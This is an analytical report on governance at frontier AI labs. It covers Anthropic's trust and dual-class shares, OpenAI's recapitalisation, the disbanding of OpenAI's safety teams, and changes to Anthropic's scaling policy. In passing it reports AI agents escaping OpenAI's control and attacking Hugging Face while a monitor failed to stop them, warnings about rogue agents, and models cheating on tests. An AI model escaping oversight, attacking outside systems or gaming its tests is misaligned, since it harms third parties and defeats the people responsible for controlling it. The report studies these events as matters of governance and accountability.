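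Outsiders can't easily tell how strong the protection is. loops found that Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with Delaware, gave shareholders no way to override the trust. Their power to do so must therefore come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The certificate also referred to an unpublished voting agreement that might restrict how the trust picks directors.

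The sale of shares would give the founders more power. A company owned by the seven founders would receive a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes will be divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share will disappear once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic will also give its other employees Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

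No outside investor could then outvote the founders, however much stock it bought. But the founders have a large financial interest of their own. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and would still own about 48 million after giving away the 80% they have pledged. And if Mowshowitz is right, employees who own valuable shares and are hard to replace can overrule the trust, much as similar employees overruled OpenAI's board in 2023.

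#### Who sits on it

According to Lichtenberg, four trustees were in office in October 2026, and one seat was empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October

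The current trustees have extensive experience running or advising large institutions, but none of them made their name in AI safety research, as Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, had. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. Governance experience may be enough to judge whether a director is competent and honest. It is less useful when the trustees have to decide whether to believe management's innocent explanation for a worrying test result.

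Someone also has to hold the trustees accountable. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a negligent trustee, but Anthropic's trust serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company can sue, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the company, but probably won't sue trustees who allowed it to do something unsafe and profitable.

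### What the attorneys general demanded from OpenAI

OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business, but dropped the idea after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI set out what the two officials got in return for not objecting to the new structure.

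An ordinary public benefit corporation has to balance its mission against profit. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have a much less strict duty. But OpenAI's rule is limited to those issues, and a director who wants a fast launch can always argue that the mission requires one, for instance because a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead.

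OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can order changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract with the company gives it the right to approve or reject steps that affect safety. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He can't be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors receive.

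Suppose OpenAI has a model ready and its tests put the risk of misuse just below the company's limit. Managers could normally release it, but Kolter's committee could still tell them to wait while outside experts repeated the tests. The company's directors could not lawfully overrule the committee on the grounds that a rival was launching the following week.

The other conditions make it harder to weaken these powers later. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or the loss of its sole right to appoint the company's directors. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI must also give advance notice of any major change to the committee's authority. The memorandum doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to get permission, but the notice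 would give the state time to go to court.

The conditions on who sits on the two boards are weaker. OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, were not also directors of the company. The rest can serve on both boards if they take annual training on their duty to the mission, some of it from the company's chief compliance officer.

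Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is slightly overstated, since the nonprofit's directors did dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but their failure to keep him out gives little reason to think the present arrangement is safer.

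OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that this would make little difference because the nonprofit still has its veto on safety. He is more concerned that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms if it has trouble selling shares to the public. Both officials are elected, and their successors may be more willing to agree.

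### Why staff and suppliers pull a company towards profit

"Amoral drift" is the tendency of companies to abandon their social commitments because of market pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term in 2017 to describe publicly traded companies. Suppose a clean factory is worth $100 a share, and a bidder who plans to let it pollute offers $110. A woman with 50 of the million shares may dislike pollution, but her decision won't affect the outcome, so she might as well take the extra $500. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds. Managers who see this coming may start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

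Hart and Zingales suggested that founders protect a company's purpose by taking power away from shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly that. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this won't be enough, because AI companies have created another group who want profits and are more powerful than shareholders. The argument runs as follows:

1. A young AI company needs scarce researchers and huge amounts of computing power, but it has little cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to it. So it pays partly in shares or rights to future profits.
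2. This changes what employees and suppliers want. People on a salary tend to prefer a stable employer. People whose shares might make them rich have more reason to support a risky plan with a large payoff, especially if they could easily find another job.
3. A cloud provider with a stake in the company gains from its growth both as an investor and as a supplier. Microsoft was reported to have paid much of its investment in OpenAI as credits for its own cloud service, and its own share price fell when news of Altman's dismissal broke.
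4. Unlike most shareholders, these people can cripple the company by withdrawing. The article calls them "superstakeholders". A board that loses its researchers or its servers has nothing left to govern.
5. The company soon needs more capital. Few investors will accept lower returns for the sake of safety, so it has to offer terms that attract the rest.

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 fit this account well, but the article uses them to develop the idea. It also acknowledges that it can only speculate about what the people involved were thinking. The gradual drift happened before that week, as OpenAI handed out shares and moved its work onto Microsoft's computers, and the board discovered the result only when it tried to use its powers.

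The argument also assumes that people with shares will push for profit. They usually have a reason to, but researchers who thought a model might kill people could use the same power to stop its release. Their threat would work only if enough of them risked their own money at the same time.

If Anthropic's sale of shares goes ahead, the founders' majority will protect the company well from a bidder like the polluting one in Hart and Zingales's story. It will offer much less protection against pressure from employees and suppliers. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, but Anthropic can't run its models without computing power from companies like them.

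One remedy the article considers is giving employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals. Somebody would have to measure safety, though, and research on similar bonuses for social goals suggests that boards set targets executives nearly always reach. Shares that employees receive after three years also won't make them worry much about harm that might come in ten. The article also considers bonds that a company needn't repay if it keeps its social promises. The company could then pay suppliers in cash instead of shares, but only if enough people were willing to buy bonds that might never be repaid.

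### What happened to other organisations with two aims

Researchers were studying mission drift, in which the aims of an organisation's funders gradually replace its founding purpose, long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 2004 the economist Burton Weisbrod warned about nonprofits that pursue commercial income. Alnoor Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair (2014) studied social enterprises, which sell things in order to do good, and found it useful to ask whether the customers are also the people the organisation wants to help.

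A lender to poor farmers earns its money from the people it is meant to help. It may charge them too much, but it can't make money without serving them. A charity that runs a café to fund a homeless shelter can let the shelter decline while the café thrives. Frontier labs are somewhere in between. Their customers pay for some safety work, but long-range research on controlling much stronger systems is more like the shelter, because a lab could neglect it and still do well commercially.

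Evidence from foundation-owned companies, which are fairly common in parts of Europe, is more encouraging. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen (2021) found that these companies have been relatively successful, and that it helps when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers and feel like owners with a long-term responsibility for the business. OpenAI's overlapping boards leave little of that distance. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but with one-year terms and frequent changes they may never come to feel like owners. The comparison is limited because foundation-owned companies in Europe don't usually need tens of billions of dollars of new capital every year.

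Mission guardians can also fail by using their power badly. Fried and Idan Reiter, also of Harvard, argue in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog that OpenAI and Anthropic let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to sacrifice. They know of only one earlier case, the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local firm, which kept selling in the territory. Fried and Reiter think the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

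Unilever did much the same thing that Microsoft offered to do in 2023, although one ice cream company is weak evidence about AI. In both cases, the board kept its formal authority over an organisation, but the activity it wanted to control looked likely to continue elsewhere.

### Why formal limits can still matter

Defenders of these structures can reply that no rule makes a promise unbreakable, but that a rule is still useful if it makes breaking the promise slower, more public and more expensive. OpenAI's recapitalisation is good evidence for this. Because OpenAI had begun as a Delaware nonprofit, the state's attorney general could act on behalf of its beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Her office reviewed the recapitalisation for more than a year and hired its own financial adviser. OpenAI had wanted to free its business from the nonprofit, but the nonprofit kept the power to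 choose the company's directors. DeepMind's founders had no public official to defend the board they wanted.

Higher costs deter a lab from dropping a safety promise only when it has less than that to gain. A lab that expects to earn $300 million by dropping a promise will probably keep it if the notice, the delay and the risk of a lawsuit would cost $500 million. If dropping it would bring in $5 billion, the same obstacles won't be enough, unless the people in charge care about more than money. The stakes have grown enormously since 2019, so a rule that was strong enough then may be too weak now.

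Whether a board is obeyed also depends on what it uses its power for. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatened the value of everybody's shares and gave employees a leader to follow if they left. A decision by Kolter's committee to hold a model back for a month would reduce the value of each employee's shares far less, and no rival employer would be ready to release the same model. The committee could also explain its decision with test results. It therefore has a better chance of being obeyed than the board had in 2023, as long as the delay is short and OpenAI isn't about to raise money.

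## What happened to OpenAI's safety teams as its products grew?

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams between May 2024 and February 2026. It had set them up to prepare for very powerful AI or to look after the company's mission. Some of their leaders left, and most other members moved to other teams. Defenders of the change say that safety researchers do better work alongside the people who build the models. Critics object that researchers who once had their own leaders now answer to managers with other goals.

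The critics' case is strongest for Superalignment, which got far less computing power than OpenAI had led people to expect, and weakest for Mission Alignment, a team of seven people.

### Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, seven months after it released ChatGPT. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains the problem the team wanted to solve. Developers train current models partly by having people judge their answers, but people won't be able to reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than themselves.

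The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to do much more of that research. It would use AI to help people check other AI systems, and search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside a model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests could detect them. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

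The Superalignment team worked on the safety of systems that did not exist yet, so no customer was waiting for its results. Other staff were already responsible for the safety of ChatGPT.

OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The New Yorker, in passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, estimated that the compute was potentially worth more than $1 billion. Leike told the magazine that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who might have left over safety had a reason to stay, so OpenAI benefited from the promise before providing any of the compute.

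Leike and his colleagues had trouble getting the computing power they were promised. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work. They said the team received an ordinary share of the computing budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra capacity between reviews, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

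The team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Was 1–2% a broken promise?

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. This figure can't be compared directly with the promised 20%, which was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The 1–2% is a share of the company's total computing power, which was growing, so we can't conclude from it that OpenAI delivered a tenth or less of what it promised.

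The promise was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The table shows what share of OpenAI's current computing power the team should have had in its first year under each reading. The fourfold growth is only an illustration.

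| Reading of the promise | If OpenAI's computing power had not grown | If it had grown fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each year | 20% | 5% |
| 5% a year | 5% | 1.25% |
| 1% in the first year, most of it in the fourth | 1% | 0.25% |

Under the first reading, 1–2% would have been enough only if OpenAI's computing power had grown at least tenfold, which is unlikely in the roughly ten months the team existed. Under the second, growth of 2.5 to 5 times would have been enough. Under the third, the team got what it was due. The New Yorker's figure therefore doesn't prove on its own that OpenAI broke its promise.

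Kahn's sources are more useful here because they used the same base as the promise, which was the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. All six said that the team never got close to 20% of it. OpenAI could still answer that it had until 2027 to deliver the rest. It had also promised the computing power to the problem, not to one team, and had said that it expected many teams to contribute.

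Those defences would be more convincing if OpenAI had kept the team or announced who would get its share. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, the exact percentage hardly matters, because a senior executive had already given up on the promise.

A researcher on the team also said that most of its computing power came from the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed that OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money. In the denial Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI disputes this reason for the allocation but not the 1–2% figure. The company did not respond to Kahn.

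All of these sources were anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications, since the team had only about 25 members after its leaders left. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much computing power it had secured as of July 2023 and how much it used for superintelligence alignment each quarter.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped coming to work. They thought he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. If the five are right, office politics contributed to the shortage along with commercial pressure.

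### Leike's reasons and Sutskever's silence

Sutskever and Leike both announced in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). Leike first wrote only "I resigned". OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o, the same week.

On Friday 17 May he explained why, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes him as saying that OpenAI was not on course to solve problems such as security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society.

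Leike had already clashed with Altman over a plan to raise trillions of dollars for a chip company. When Altman told staff that he had "looped in" the safety teams, Leike messaged him, urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved the plan. Leike's complaint was partly about research funding and partly about executives using the safety teams' name without their consent.

He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him a reason to think badly of OpenAI. But Kahn's sources supported his claim about computing power, and many former colleagues could have contradicted him when he made it.

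Sutskever made no such criticism. In his farewell message he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial. In his memo to the board months earlier, he had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted to avoid harming his former colleagues. His lack of public criticism is poor evidence that he was satisfied, especially given the agreements OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign.

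OpenAI told the remaining members of Superalignment that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. But the approach they described relied much more on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to control future ones. They may have been right that this was a better way to learn, though it was a change from the research plan that OpenAI had called vital less than a year before.

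### The agreements that kept people quiet

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. People who leave a company normally expect to keep their vested equity, but the news site Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements put it at risk.

According to Kahn, departing employees had to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI could take back their vested equity if they criticised it publicly or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign would also lose the equity.

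Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that it was correcting the paperwork, and that former employees who were worried could come to him. Later that month, OpenAI wrote to former employees to release them from the promise, unless it bound both sides, and to say it would not cancel their vested equity.

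OpenAI may never have used the clause, but the threat could still have kept people quiet. Under these terms, researchers would have said nothing whether they left happily or in despair, so silence before May 2024 is almost no evidence of what they thought. Criticism from that period deserves more weight, because the critics believed they could lose a great deal by speaking. The agreements also help explain why Kahn's sources wouldn't give their names, since some of them feared losing their equity.

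Former employees' silence since then means a little more, though some may stay quiet because they still own shares or want work elsewhere in the industry. Money can affect the critics as well. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) cites an online commenter who proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they own and how much they have sold. That seems fair, though critics may still be right even if they are rich.

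### AGI Readiness

OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team and moved the team's work into other departments, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The team considered policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported the resignation of its leader, Miles Brundage, in October 2024.

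OpenAI had made no public promise of resources to this team. Policy researchers need little computing power, but they do need permission to publish unwelcome conclusions. Brundage said he expected to have more impact in the nonprofit sector, where he would have more independence and freedom to publish. He left on good terms, and OpenAI offered to support his new work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit earlier that year because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He also said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one former employee's account, but it fits Brundage's more polite reason for leaving.

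Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, resigned after Brundage left. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that she was worried about how the culture had changed since so many important colleagues left, and thought she could do more for safety elsewhere. Her case suggests that departures can cause more departures, because a researcher who would have tolerated the company's commercial plans may leave once the people she came to work with have gone.

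### Mission Alignment

OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman announced Joshua Achiam as the team's leader the same day Murati announced her departure. By February 2026 the company had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees to other teams, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

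Achiam became "chief futurist". He still described his job as helping to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, according to *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026). He left OpenAI in July 2026, about five months later.

The Mission Alignment team was probably less important than Çıtak (2026) makes it sound in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, which treats its dissolution as a continuation of what happened to Superalignment. Superalignment had a technical research programme and a large public promise of computing power, while Mission Alignment had seven people and a broad purpose. The dissolution of Mission Alignment is some evidence of how OpenAI saw its mission, but little evidence of how carefully the company tested its models.

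### Why Hitzig and Robinson left

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week as the news about Mission Alignment. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) lists her among the senior people who left AI companies that week, and says her resignation came with a New York Times essay.

OpenAI had just begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig worried that a company selling advertisements would be tempted to influence people using what they tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, since AI is expensive to run. OpenAI had said that it would label advertisements and keep them from affecting ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected it to follow those rules at first and then weaken them as it came to depend on the income, as she thought Facebook had done.

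Of the reasons people gave for leaving OpenAI, hers is the most directly related to commercial pressure. But she was predicting what advertising would do to the company, not reporting a skipped safety test.

In October 2026, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had overseen OpenAI's launch reports and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the rules that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs.

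OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that Robinson argued this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He thought AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

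Robinson's main example was an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), a Chinese retelling of his essay, adds that OpenAI strengthened its defences afterwards, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised the alarm but did not stop the model, and two and a half hours passed before somebody ended the training run by hand. Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, none of his colleagues had practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

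Robinson blamed the pace of launches, not his colleagues' intentions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him calling them smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". Commercial pressure could explain that pace, but people who sincerely believe they must build AGI before a careless rival does might move just as fast.

The same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Achiam replied publicly that it mattered a great deal what kind of information was involved. Most companies would have dismissed them for passing on technical secrets, but if they had tried to warn someone about a danger, the dismissals would support Robinson's criticism of the culture. Bot Mutiny found no reported link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

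### The case for integration

The argument for moving safety researchers into other teams is reasonable. After OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, several AI safety experts outside the company told The Information that separating the team from other researchers might have been a mistake all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". A separate team can also find it harder to affect how colleagues train a model. A safety researcher on the training team who notices a model learning to cheat on its tests can ask for a change that afternoon, whereas a separate team might discover the problem a month later, when fixing it would delay a launch.

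Altman and Brockman made a similar argument in their reply to Leike, calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Some of OpenAI's history supports their argument, since the company's work on human feedback served both safety and products.

OpenAI also defends learning from products that are already in use. In a statement quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, another of Mowshowitz's essays, the company says it once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. That belief made it too cautious with weak systems such as GPT-2, which it held back for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks learning from the current one is the way to make the next one safe. It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

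This is a serious answer to Robinson. People did find many faults in early chatbots by using them, and a small research team could not have imagined all of them in advance. The disagreement is about whether the next failure will still be small enough to learn from. A chatbot's makers can correct it after it gives bad advice, but if a group of agents breaks into a hospital's computers, patients may be harmed before anyone can respond. OpenAI's approach therefore made more sense in 2023 than it does for the agents of 2026.

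OpenAI says it recognises this. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson told Reuters (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). Days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety tests. It had also stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International. It told Bloomberg that it was tightening the security of its research systems, using more outside testers and improving live monitoring.

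Cancelling a finished model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to cancel Astra is much better evidence of caution than a general promise to be careful. The decision came after a series of embarrassing incidents, when releasing another unsafe model could have cost OpenAI even more. But commercial motives can still make a company cautious, and one that cared only about its launch dates would probably have released Astra anyway.

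The Astra decision does not address Leike's complaint, however. OpenAI could get better at testing the model it is about to sell while doing less research on how to control a system much more capable than any it has. Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor fit with much traditional work on AI safety. He said OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects", as Tech Brew reports. When The New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's confusion proves little, but the request should have been easy to meet if the Superalignment researchers were still doing the same work in other teams.

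### How to tell integration from absorption

The most useful evidence would be a record of what the 25 or so reassigned Superalignment researchers did next. If, a year later, 20 of them were still working mainly on controlling systems smarter than people, with more computing power than before, the integration would have succeeded. If 20 were instead making ChatGPT better at refusing harmful requests, they would still be doing safety work, but OpenAI would have given up most of the research it had promised.

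Computing budgets would also help if OpenAI reported them on the same basis throughout. It would need to separate long-range research from the testing of new products, because the combined total could rise while long-range research shrank.

A safety team's authority is harder to measure. A safety researcher inside a product team may hear about problems earlier, but the manager who decides her promotion may also be responsible for launching on time. Outsiders would need to know how often such researchers asked for a delay, how often they got one, and whether they could appeal to someone with no stake in the launch date. OpenAI has such a body, its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the committee in September 2026.

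The cancellation of Astra would be a good case to examine. If researchers on the model's own team found the problem, asked for a halt and got one, integration worked as its defenders say it should. If managers wanted to go ahead and the committee had to stop them, the case would show that OpenAI still needs people whose authority is separate from the launch.

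## Has Anthropic resisted the pressures its founders left behind?

Anthropic has sometimes put safety ahead of sales since its founders left OpenAI. It held back its first chatbot in 2022, and in 2026 it took steps to pause training while it investigated its models' misbehaviour. But in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to stop building stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind, citing competition as one reason. Outsiders can compare its published promises fairly easily, but judging its current risks is much harder because Anthropic keeps most of the best evidence confidential.

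### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders believed that a company worried about AI had to build frontier models itself. Its researchers could then study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, which a rival might not let them examine. And because it competed with other labs for customers and staff, it could set standards that they would feel pressure to copy. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", as opposed to a race to the bottom, in which each lab cuts its testing to launch before the others.

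Suppose one lab starts publishing tests of whether its models can help someone make a biological weapon. Customers of rival labs ask why those labs have no such tests, a few worried researchers move to the first lab, and legislators base a law on the tests. The rivals then have selfish reasons to start testing too.

Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's own in 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic can't take all the credit, since the British government also asked leading labs for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

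A strong new competitor gives every other lab another reason to hurry, and this downside of the theory is harder to measure. Publishing a framework also requires a lab to give up much less than delaying a model does, so the spread of frameworks doesn't show that rivals would copy a real sacrifice.

### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. The company says it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up AI progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and soon had the best-known AI product in the world. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

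The delay probably cost Anthropic a lot, but its founders could not have known how much, because nobody had yet shown how popular a chatbot could be. Anthropic had few customers at the time and no enormous contracts to pay for. As a small company, it may also have needed the time to prepare to serve the public. The decision is good evidence that the founders were sincere, but only weak evidence of what the company would do now.

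Anthropic ended the delay because it saw less point in holding back once other labs had released comparable models. It used similar reasoning in 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy.

### A company with bills to pay

Anthropic's revenue was $787 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to documents that Bloomberg saw and Fortune (2026) described. The research firm Sacra, citing the company's securities filing, puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $17 billion. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025. Growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

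Anthropic's losses look worse than they are. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a net loss of almost $42 billion for 2025, about nine times that year's revenue. But Anthropic had projected an operating loss of only $5.2 billion, so most of the $42 billion probably came from accounting charges, not from the cost of running the business. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $567 million after about $2 billion of charges for matching donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

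Anthropic isn't short of money today, and its need to grow comes mainly from its spending commitments. After Anthropic's confidential filing in June 2026, InterCapital counted about $145 billion of commitments in three disclosed computing deals. Anthropic's October filing put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If it paid that in equal parts over ten years, computing alone would take about $80 billion a year, which is all of its revenue at the annual rate Sacra estimated for October.

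These commitments make delays more expensive. Customers mostly pay for what they use, so revenue can fall quickly, while the contracts fix payments years in advance. Suppose a lab has revenue of $22 billion a quarter and owes $20 billion a quarter for computers. It delays its next model by six months for safety tests, and a rival's newer model takes 15% of its sales. Its quarterly revenue falls to $18.7 billion but its bill stays the same, so a $2 billion profit becomes a $1.3 billion loss. A lab that rented its computers by the month could have cut its bill.

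Some of Anthropic's contracts are more flexible than that. It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a deal that runs until May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and some of them may value a reliable model more than the newest one.

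Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. By the end of 2024 they had committed up to $10 billion between them. More recently Anthropic agreed to take up to five gigawatts of new computing capacity from Amazon and five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. Google also competes with Anthropic by selling Gemini. Both investors gain if Anthropic grows, but Anthropic depends less on either of them than OpenAI depended on Microsoft in 2019, because it can buy computing power from several companies. Neither has publicly pressed it to launch sooner or test less. The other investors, who put in $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, also need Anthropic to grow a great deal to justify the price they paid.

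### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters on dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model.

In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The promise remained in place for more than two years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

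Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog of the policy's revisions. It was still the current version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 Sept 2023 | Safety levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | A general case for safety instead of fixed tests; full assessments every six months instead of three |
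| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No requirement for ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | Conditional commitments, public goals and risk reports instead of the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | A clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
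| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A new threshold for biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Another revision of the research threshold; fewer staff with access to fully unredacted reports |

Some of the early changes loosened the rules. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, as it admitted in a list of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It then doubled the interval between rounds, saying that the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. In May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, and it put ASL-3 into effect for the first time that same month. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users tricking a model rather than from an employee stealing it. That is plausible,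 but the timing invites suspicion because the company relaxed a standard just as it had to start meeting it.

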